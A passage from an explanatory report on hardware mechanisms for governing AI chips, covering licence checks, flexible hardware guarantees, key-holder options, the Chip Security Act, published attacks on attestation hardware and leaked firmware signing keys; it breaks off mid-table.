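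A licence check could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. If unlicensed chips ran at 1% of normal speed, for example, an owner whose renewal was late could still save work and shut down properly. But an owner with 100,000 unlicensed H100s could also do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones, enough to reach the EU threshold in about 116 days at Shavit's figure for the chip's speed.

Ansari cites RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) as pointing out that the H100 already counts its own operations, so a licence could cap that count. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to measure a chip's computation but the easiest to defeat, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

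### Petrie's security blocks

A licence check in one place gives an attacker one thing to defeat. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or directing data from one part of the chip to another, and does it only while it has permission. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the jobs they do. The procedure goes like this:

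1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, the party that holds the licence key.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid and the nonce is right, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
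5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job until it receives another licence.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a licence.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attestation scheme fails if the owner extracts the chip's private key. In the main version of Petrie's design, the blocks contain a public key and no secret, so an owner who took the chip apart would still have to alter its circuits.

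The authoriser holds the secret licence key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and if somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries or regions, using a different key for each batch of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. Licences that last for days would leave time to repair a broken connection.

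The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it after manufacture. This stops an owner from substituting another key, but it also ties the chip permanently to one key holder, even if that holder later becomes the owner's enemy.

The authoriser would also have to use the key constantly. Each block needs its own licence, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each chip would need a billion licences at every renewal. If licences were renewed daily, the authoriser would sign about 11,600 a second. No committee could consider them one by one, so computers would have to sign them under rules people had agreed beforehand.

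### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie's blocks enforce a single rule, that the chip needs a licence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), an idea from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, would let people change a chip's rules after it leaves the factory. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. It also requires that nobody be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the device, even with sophisticated physical tampering.

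The 2025 design adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, encrypt them, and sign statements about them. Both processors sit in a sealed enclosure that is supposed to detect tampering and then erase the signing key. The enclosure could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

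For example, a rule could limit the number of operations used to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind a piece of the model and sends that count with the piece in a signed receipt. When chips combine their results, the receiving processor adds up the counts and blocks any step that would take the total over the limit. Enforcing the limit this way doesn't require the owner to report anything.

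Such rules work only for facts that the processor can measure. A program that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the holes or exploit them.

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with Petrie's blocks. The blocks are spread across the chip without a protective boundary, but an attacker has to defeat thousands of them. The guarantee processor is easier to shield but is a single point of failure. All the chip's traffic passes through it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. Ansari says both designs need research and development, and suggests using the existing counters for cooperative companies in the meantime.

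### How the rules change

The guarantee processor installs new rules only if the right parties have signed them. The design does not specify who those parties are, and they could range from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

An owner might refuse to install a new rule they dislike. The guarantee processor could therefore require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. The people in charge of the rules could change the interval.

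Forced updates let whoever controls the update key stop every chip within three months by withholding the next update, even if today's rules forbid nothing. A buyer who wants to know whether a chip only reports what software it runs should ask both what the current rules forbid and what happens if the updates stop.

One way to limit this power is to have baseline rules take over when a licence or the full rules expire. The chips might then keep working in small clusters, or running certain jobs that nobody can ever forbid.

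Dalrymple's original plan went further by having the rules restrict later rules, so that no update could ever make the chips report to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably not feasible for early versions. It would require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update and that is correct from the start, along with a formal language that can define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" exactly. Even then, the people with power over the rules might not choose to limit that power.

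The report therefore suggests that the best way to preserve the plan's intent is to use the chips for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners accept voluntarily for a fixed period, and to leave out forced updates. Without forced updates, some owners will not install security fixes. Verifiers can respond by rejecting attestation reports from outdated firmware, which pressures the owner to update but leaves the chip running.

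### Counting signatures

Several governments could share control by requiring a minimum number of signatures. Let n be the number of governments with a key and k the number of signatures an update needs. If r governments refuse, n − r are left to sign. The update fails when n − r is smaller than k, so the smallest number of refusals that blocks it is

r = n − k + 1

If an update needs signatures from three of five governments, 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 refusals block it. If all five must sign, each government has a veto. If one signature is enough, any government can approve an update alone, and all five would have to refuse to block it.

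The same threshold also determines how many keys a thief has to steal. The table assumes that each government has a 5% chance of failing to sign a routine update and a 5% chance of having its key stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Chance that a routine update fails | Chance that a thief can approve an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
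| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

Requiring only one of the five governments' signatures keeps the chips running through almost any dispute, but it lets the least careful or least honest government set the standard for all. Requiring all five means that no government has to accept a rule it opposes, but one government, or one lost key, can stop everything. Requiring three limits both problems as long as the governments act independently. If three of them are close allies, they can impose rules on the other two, so requiring four would be safer for the minority.

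The effect of one government's refusal depends on what the governments are voting on. If they are voting on a new restriction, a refusal leaves the old rules in place, so the veto protects each government from the others. If they are voting on a licence renewal or a forced update, a refusal eventually stops the chips, so any one government can shut them all down.

An agreement could use two thresholds for this reason. New restrictions might need four signatures out of five, and routine renewals only two. Any two governments could then block a new restriction, and four would have to refuse renewal to shut the chips down. But two allied governments could also keep renewing licences for a project the other three wanted to stop.

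*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* favours approval by several major states if governments choose to enforce rules through the chips, because one state would then find it hard to use the rules for its own political ends. But a state that can make advanced chips can leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. The report summarises a simple model in which the agreement is stable if three conditions hold. Other states would have to detect a breach quickly enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less. The states must see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination. They must also consider winning less than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

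With these figures, a government would do roughly as well by breaking the agreement as by staying in it. If the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that cared more about winning, or less about catastrophe, would leave. These numbers describe beliefs that nobody can measure well, so the model is more useful for showing what an agreement depends on than for predicting whether it would last.

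### Four possible key holders

A group of governments is one of four candidates for the key that a chip's licences or rules depend on.

| Key holder | Best case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It already signs the firmware and can fix a flaw quickly | It can use the key against customers, or obey a government that orders it to |
| One government | It can stop smuggled chips and answers to its own courts | It can shut down foreign owners during a dispute |
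| Group of governments | No single state can impose rules on the rest | Deadlock can stop chips, and a bloc can outvote the others |
| Chip's owner | Stolen chips are useless to the thief, and no outsider gains power | The owner can approve forbidden work |

The chip maker could hold the key without any new institution. It can already sign firmware that disables a chip, so holding a licence key would add less to its power than it first seems, but would make using that power routine. The maker could refuse to renew a customer's licence because the customer had bought a competitor's chips, and the customer would have to stop work before a court heard the case.

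Control by one government suits export law, where the government already decides who may have the chip, but foreign buyers can also see the danger of that control. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or withdrew from purchases, partly out of concern that the United States could control the aircraft through its software. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given the US government access to encryption keys in consumer devices. European and Asian firms promoted their alternatives as more private. These examples show that buyers react to foreign control, though cost also mattered for the F-35, and an AI developer has fewer alternatives than an air force.

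Owner-held keys are useful even though the owner is the party a regulator suspects. They help against theft, one of the problems Petrie wanted an off switch to solve, because a thief could not start stolen chips without the owner's signature. The owner could also publicly commit the chips to a rule for a year, in a form that others can check and the owner cannot cancel early.

The case for an outside licence key is weak for ordinary commercial chips, because reports and inspections can catch most of the same violations and a mistaken refusal would stop lawful work immediately. The case is stronger for owners that fines and courts cannot reach, such as terrorist groups or a powerful state that has broken a treaty. However, a powerful state is also the owner most able to defeat the lock, so the lock is least certain to work against it.

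### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal of 2025 and 2026, would require much less of chips than any of these designs. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025 to help the government find AI chips smuggled to China. A House committee backed it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Bill Huizenga, its main sponsor in the House, offered a revised text for the annual defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce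 names. The text accepts several methods:

| Method | Who vouches for the chip |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Whoever carries out the audit |
| Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for | A US-based company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable |
| A location check based on signal delay | The chip's key and the operator of a trusted server |
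| Another method that gives Commerce significant confidence | Depends on the method |

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but a chip doesn't have to sign them. A company that keeps secure control of its chips could comply without using any of the cryptography in this report.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions. It lists kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, as examples. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid these requirements, and it leaves the department's other powers over exports unchanged. It also tells the department to study ways to prevent unauthorised use and lets it require improved mechanisms later.

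*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised the committee's March version, though Rehman disclaimed legal expertise. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date could put missing chips back before the auditor arrives. The March version also gave Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the bill of May 2025. By Rehman's count, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed.

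The June text is also weaker on reporting. In the March wording that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, but in June the rule only "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that its chips had stopped responding and not report it.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a July 2025 letter in which the association and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The association objected again in March 2026, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to the news site Infobae.

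Huizenga's text partly meets the request for a review. Commerce has to consult the industry, estimate the costs and report to Congress within 210 days, before it issues a final rule.

The claim that location checks are unworkable fits poorly with other evidence. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Infobae, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that of course they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, compared with more than $500 million to design one leading AI chip.

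The practical objections that CSIS collects vary in strength. The objection that smugglers could use a VPN to route traffic through another place applies to a check that looks up an internet address, but not to one that measures delay, because the detour only makes the chip seem farther away. A fairer objection is that some data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies leave some chips switched off. A chip that doesn't respond is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

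CSIS also points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases. This limits what the Act can achieve even if every check works. Other proposals deal with rented computing. The Standard describes one of them, the Remote Access Security Act, as giving Commerce authority over access to chips through foreign data centres.

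### Backdoors and kill switches

China's government saw the prospect of controls in chips as a threat. According to CSIS, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulators cited claims by US experts that someone could use the chips to track their users or could disable the chips remotely.

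Transformer reports that Nvidia denied it, saying that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas for GPUs. Transformer adds that neither a location check nor the Chip Security Act requires them. The Act's text supports this. Signing a nonce to show roughly where a chip is doesn't let the server stop the chip or read its data.

There was no public evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. But Nvidia's statement covers only what the chips contain, and a foreign buyer also has to consider what a later firmware update could add. Petrie's 2024 design would deliver a licence check through such an update. Nvidia signs the firmware, and the US government has authority over Nvidia. An owner can refuse an update but would miss the security fixes that come with it. The Chinese regulators therefore had reason to worry about who holds the firmware-signing key, even if they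 had no grounds for saying that a kill switch already existed.

Open designs would help more than denials. Supporters of flexHEGs want the source code and hardware plans published, and want outside experts to take apart a random sample of chips to confirm that they match the published designs. Such checks could show that a chip contains no hidden switch, but the key holder could still sign a bad update later unless the chip also required other parties' signatures.

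### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had already released its own location check when its trade association called the Act's requirements untested in March 2026. Nvidia introduced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TRT World described it before its release as optional software that data-centre operators would install to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It would estimate each chip's location using the chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

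On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The company said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the nearly 4 million Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone.

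Fleet Intelligence is a reporting system, and a customer who refuses to install it may be unable to buy more chips. The software was optional at first, for owners' own benefit, and later became a condition of doing business for some of them. Schoen described the same pattern for attestation in general.

It also concentrates trust in one company. Nvidia certifies the chips' identities, writes the software and runs the servers that measure the delay. Commerce can audit the results, but a foreign customer who suspects a false location report has no independent server to check it against. Letting other organisations run some of the servers would reduce this problem, though Nvidia would still certify the chips.

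### From locating chips to licensing them

The Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act by November 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed this and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include all three in the final package. Her unnamed sources said the bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it had passed one every year for half a century.

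The Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off, though Foster wanted both from the start. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described his plan for rules that would track chips and prevent them from starting without a proper export licence. He accepted that the second goal was technically harder.

Foster now plans to introduce the other half as a separate bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Commerce Department grants export licences, so it or a company acting for it would probably hold the key. That would give one government control over the chips, which is the arrangement foreign buyers have most reason to fear. Foster's bill would also have to specify what happens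 to a lawful owner whose renewal comes late. The question doesn't arise under the Chip Security Act or Fleet Intelligence, because neither stops a chip.

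## Can hardware keep its keys from the person who owns it?

Nvidia's location check and the hospital's key broker both assume that a chip can hold a secret that the people who control the chip cannot extract. Supporters of owner control need only a chip that keeps its keys from malware and thieves, because the owner has no reason to attack it. Cloud customers and treaty inspectors need a chip that can withstand attack by an organisation that has it in its own building and can take as long as it likes.

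### What someone can do with one extracted key

An attacker who extracts a protected server's attestation key gets more than the data on that server. As with a leaked TPM key, ordinary software on another machine can use the key to sign false reports that pass every check.

A stolen key can harm people who never used the machine it came from. An attacker could extract the key from their own server and use it to pose as the hospital's cloud server. The key broker would receive a report that appeared to come from a genuine processor running the right program, and would release the key to the records.

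A verifier that accepts any genuine chip therefore depends on every chip of that kind, wherever it is. Suppose each chip has only a one in 100,000 chance of losing its key in a given year. With 100,000 chips in use, the chance that at least one loses its key is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000

or about 63%. With a million chips, it is more than 99.99%.

An attacker who has extracted a chip's key can keep signing false reports until someone identifies the compromised key and the maker revokes its certificate. A forged report looks like a real one, so the verifier needs some other clue, such as one chip appearing to run in two places at once. Even after revocation, if inspectors learn in December that a developer extracted a chip's key sometime that year, they can't tell which of the chip's workload certificates are genuine. A public log would show when each certificate appeared, but inspectors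 would also need to know when the key was extracted.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from which Milan, one generation of AMD server processors, derives its signing keys. Someone with that secret can also work out the keys for later firmware versions, so a report that a Milan machine is up to date no longer proves that it is.

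### The published record

TPMs have had several failures of this kind. In 2017, researchers found that some Infineon TPMs generated keys so weak that an attacker could calculate the private halves. In 2019, another team recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip, also using only software. The makers issued fixes in both cases. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPMs with two to three hours of physical access and about $200 of equipment. AMD replied that its processors are not usually designed to stop physical attacks.

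The results for server processors are more recent and matter more for cloud customers and AI rules. The table below lists physical attacks first. The prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), KU Leuven, SecurityWeek and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. They cover equipment but not the researchers' time or skill.

| Result | Assurance lost | Access and rough budget | Makers' response |
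|---|---|---|---|
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, and the truth of their reports; less effect on AMD | Control of the server's software and brief physical access; under $200 | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Secrecy of keys on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | Control of the operating system and physical access; cheap off-the-shelf parts | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
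| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Secrecy of data in Intel SGX; integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines | Limited physical access; under €50 | Intel, AMD and Arm: out of scope |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Secrecy of data in Intel SGX, including attestation keys | Physical access; up to $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Secrecy of memory that AMD's processors protect | $10 of equipment | AMD issued firmware mitigations |
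| Fabricked (April 2026) | Secrecy of AMD's protected virtual machines, and the truth of their reports | Control of the server's firmware; no physical access | AMD issued firmware updates |

A treaty inspector has to assume that a state could afford any of these attacks. A cloud company or one of its technicians could afford them too. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who received a forged report would see no sign of the forgery.

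The TEE.fail result also affects AI chips, because a customer who rents a protected GPU also relies on the main processor's report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that this is still true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that breaking the processor's protection also breaks the GPU's attestation. The reported attack uses the processor's keys, so it does not show that anyone has extracted the private key inside an Nvidia GPU. Even so, the customer can no longer be sure that the AI model is running in a protected environment.

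Nvidia's protections were not built to resist a hostile owner either. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the H100's security features, designed for clouds with many customers, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Attestation can also fail when no key has leaked, because a genuine report may come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way to combine attestation with an encrypted connection. The team tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection. None prevented a client from checking a legitimate server but encrypting its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others, and received a high severity rating. Because the flaw is in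 the protocol, engineers can fix it without new chips. The IETF working group on the subject is adding formal verification to its standards.

### What the makers promise

Chipmakers' responses to an attack depend more on how the attacker gets in than on what the attacker gains. Fabricked and DDRop both let an attacker forge reports. Fabricked works through the server's firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted because the cloud company controls it, so the attack defeated a protection AMD had promised. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and issued updates for its processors. AMD and Intel said they had not promised protection against DDRop, which needs physical access.

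AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its notice on TEE.fail, says the company has no plans for mitigations. But AMD did issue firmware mitigations for BadRAM, and The Hacker News reports that Battering RAM later bypassed them.

Intel is more explicit about what customers get. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that the memory encryption in its server chips gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and does not stop that person from altering data or replaying old data. Intel had published this limit in 2021. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processor generations among those the later research covers, so turning the mode on does not protect against every physical attack.

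Schneier (2025) rejected the makers' position in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how companies sell the technology. A customer who hears that a server keeps data secret even from the cloud company will assume this includes the company's technicians. The makers are right that their technical documents exclude physical attacks, and the protection they do offer is worth having, because most of a cloud company's staff, and nearly all of the hackers who might break into it, never touch the servers.

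Better protection is possible, but only with new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a property of the processors' memory encryption that an update cannot change. The older SGX in home PCs did not have this weakness, so it was better protected in this respect when it kept film keys from home users than the current version that keeps patient records from cloud companies. According to an explanation quoted in a comment under Schneier's post, the early versions encrypted at most 256MB of memory, while a server may have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would slow it down badly.

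In the meantime, *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. A customer would accept an attestation report only if it came from a genuine chip and a known organisation had endorsed that chip as one of its own. Intel suggests a similar scheme, in which the platform's owner shows during attestation which machines it controls. An attacker with a key from a server at home would fail the check, because no cloud company had endorsed that server. Large data centres also have guards and cameras, which make it harder for an outsider to attach equipment to a server.

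This works well when the customer is worried about outsiders. It doesn't protect against a cloud company that attacks its own servers, because the same company vouches for them. A regulator checking an AI developer's own data centre has the same problem.

Some AI verification schemes do not protect against physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of large AI models, relies on the security of Intel and Nvidia hardware and places such attacks out of scope. That is reasonable for a company that wants to show its customers a test result, but the design cannot settle a dispute between governments, because each would suspect the other of attacking the hardware.

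### Proof, response and evidence

Engineers have three ways to deal with an owner who opens the device. A tamper-proof device would keep its secrets whatever the owner did. Nobody can guarantee that, so in practice the term means that breaking in costs more than the secret is worth. A tamper-responding device uses sensors to detect an intrusion and erases its keys before the intruder reaches them, as bank card terminals do. A tamper-evident device can be opened, but opening it leaves a mark, such as a broken seal, for an inspector to find.

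Tamper response has to work quickly and almost never trigger by mistake. If an owner has 100,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, and false alarms permanently disable one in a thousand every year, the owner loses 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these losses but also make tampering easier. Erasing the keys without destroying the chip would be cheaper, but someone would then have to inspect the chip and give it new keys.

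Tamper evidence is cheaper and more forgiving, but it works only if someone inspects the device. Inspection does not get the key back, and the owner can sign anything with it between the break-in and the inspection.

Ansari argues that a treaty needs tamper evidence backed by inspection, on the model of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, takes samples and watches by camera and satellite. A country can still divert uranium, but it runs a serious risk of exposure. In the same way, a government's attack on its own AI chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, in the chips or in gaps in the registry.

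Ansari considers three kinds of adversary. A company that wants to avoid licence fees will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware and similar measures can address. A well-funded criminal group can also attack some chips physically. For both, Ansari thinks it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. A state has specialised laboratories and can defeat almost any single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that a state inserts a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, affecting a whole production run. Seals and enclosures don't help with that, because the weakness is already in the chip when it is sealed.

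The point about thousands of chips holds for attacks that require a laboratory, but it is weaker for today's servers because the attacks of 2025 and 2026 don't require one. Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as taking three minutes. The earlier example of a forbidden training run used about 3,800 GPUs, or 475 servers with eight GPUs each. At three minutes per server, attacking them all would take about 24 hours, although preparing the machines would take longer. A state could manage this, so on present hardware the inspectors would have to rely on detecting the attacks.

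Inspectors' chance of catching a state that breaks into its servers depends on how many it has to open. If 475 out of 12,500 servers have broken seals, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the seals reveal only half of the break-ins, the inspector would have to check 120 for the same chance. But if the state needs only one extracted key, only one server has a broken seal, and the inspector would have to check 11,250 of the 12,500.

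Inspectors therefore have to make a single key useless for hiding a large run, which they could do by requiring each registered chip to account for its own working hours. A state could then use an extracted key to falsify the hours of only one chip. To hide 3,800 chips, it would have to extract keys on a scale that inspectors are likely to notice. Ansari's proposal works much better with such accounts than with seals alone.

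### The hope for secure enclosures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealed enclosures meant to resist even highly motivated states. If they did, governments could rely on a chip's reports between inspections and perhaps inspect less often. Tamper response would also benefit owners. The report suggests it as a precaution for exported chips in case a foreign government seizes them.

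The authors are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They estimate that achieving very high physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years. They also note that no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, and that money alone will not produce one quickly. A government that wanted to require such protection would first have to define how much is enough.

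For the early years, their plan looks much like Ansari's. The first systems might rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and security cameras, and might wipe their memory if a sensor detected an intruder. Engineers would learn from the flaws that turned up. The authors expect people to find occasional flaws even after governments have reviewed the designs, and would keep inspections and whistleblowers as a backstop.

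The two positions differ mainly in how much they expect the enclosure to achieve eventually. The evidence so far favours planning around Ansari's standard. Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the guarantee processor or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack. He also doubts that the 40,000 transistors allotted to each of Petrie's blocks leave enough room for defences, judging by what smartcards and payment terminals need. Baker and colleagues still list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the open problems. None of this shows that the enclosures will fail, and the attacks on today's servers are weak evidence about hardware designed to resist its owner. But signing a treaty that depends on such enclosures would be unwise before anyone has built one.

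### Which adversary present hardware can stop

| Adversary | Assurance from present hardware | Test that would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on the owner's machine | Good. Software attacks on security chips do occur, but updates usually fix them | A software attack on current chips that no update can repair |
| Thief with a stolen machine | Fair. It stops most thieves, but not a skilled one with several hours and modest equipment | Independent teams fail to recover keys from stolen machines in a week |
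| Company that runs the servers | Good against staff and hackers who work remotely, if the firmware is current; poor against someone who can attach equipment | The published physical attacks, and new variations, fail on a new generation of processors |
| State that owns the chips | Poor without inspections; unproven with them | Expert teams cannot extract keys from sealed units without the inspectors noticing |

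Supporters of owner control care about the first two rows, and the hardware handles those reasonably well. A Heads laptop or a Pixel with its owner's key faces malware and the occasional thief, and a strong disk passphrase still protects the files if the security chip fails.

The "good" in the company row is less settled than the one for malware, because two of the AMD results from 2026 needed no physical access. A hacker who had taken over a cloud company's systems might have been able to use them. AMD's updates address Fabricked, but no update can undo the leak of a Milan server's root secret, so a cautious customer would ask for a newer processor.

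For the test in the last row, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by the US standards institute NIST could try to break proposed designs. For an enclosure, the organisers could give sealed units to teams from rival countries for several months. Inspectors would then receive a mixture of opened and untouched units and try to tell them apart.

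Such a test needs a fair number of units. Even if the inspectors correctly identified 30 out of 30 opened units, their true miss rate could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. They would need a perfect score on about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. At $30,000 a chip, 300 units would cost $9 million. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the new chips might have the same weakness.

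## Have key holders kept their keys safe and used them fairly?

If a company leaks the private key it uses to sign a chip's software, an attacker can use that key instead of breaking into the chip. Someone who buys a PC with its factory keys relies on the PC maker, Microsoft and several suppliers to keep their keys secret and to block bad software promptly. The buyer also relies on the companies that check attestation reports to turn machines away only for good reasons, and Schoen doubted in 2003 that they would.

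### Test keys in finished products

Many PC makers build their firmware on code they buy from a supplier such as American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI includes a sample platform key for testing Secure Boot and expects makers to replace it before selling their machines. The sample key's certificate is named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", but Acer, Dell, Lenovo and others sold machines that still contained it.

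For its report *PKfail* (2024), the firmware-security company Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images and found test keys in more than 10% of them. It found 22 different keys and counted almost 850 affected models. The oldest image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. By September 2024 the count had risen to 972 models, according to Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw now affects 972 devices and 791 firmware*.

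Suppliers shared these keys with many business partners, so none of them was really secret. Someone, apparently an employee of a firmware developer, made the private half of one key public by posting it on the code-sharing site GitHub in a file with a four-character password. The file stayed there for at least four months. Binarly found that key in 364 products. An attacker with the private half and administrator access to one of these machines can rewrite its Secure Boot lists.

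A public notice described the problem in 2016, but makers were still shipping firmware with test keys eight years later. Such firmware became less common from 2017 to 2020 and then more common again. The numbers fell sharply after Binarly's announcement in July 2024, which named the makers and came with a public demonstration. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025, so makers apparently stopped shipping test keys within a year of Binarly's announcement.

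Repairs to machines already in use have been patchier. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists 15 companies in its notice *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). Supermicro reported a fix. Intel replied that it no longer supported the products. Nine companies still had the status "unknown" when CERT/CC last revised the notice, in January 2025.

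Binarly also set up a website where anyone could check a firmware image. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported test keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or 7.8%. (The article gives 8.5%, which is the ratio of bad images to clean ones.) The affected machines included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to use the site, so the share among all PCs may be lower.

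### Leaked firmware keys

On many Intel PCs, a feature called Boot Guard checks the firmware itself before the processor runs it. The hardware contains a hash in fuses that ties the machine to the maker's key. Matrosov and Pagani list several leaks of the private keys behind this check and of related keys:

| Source of the leak | Private keys exposed | What they affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo supplier, October 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one for a sensor chip | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
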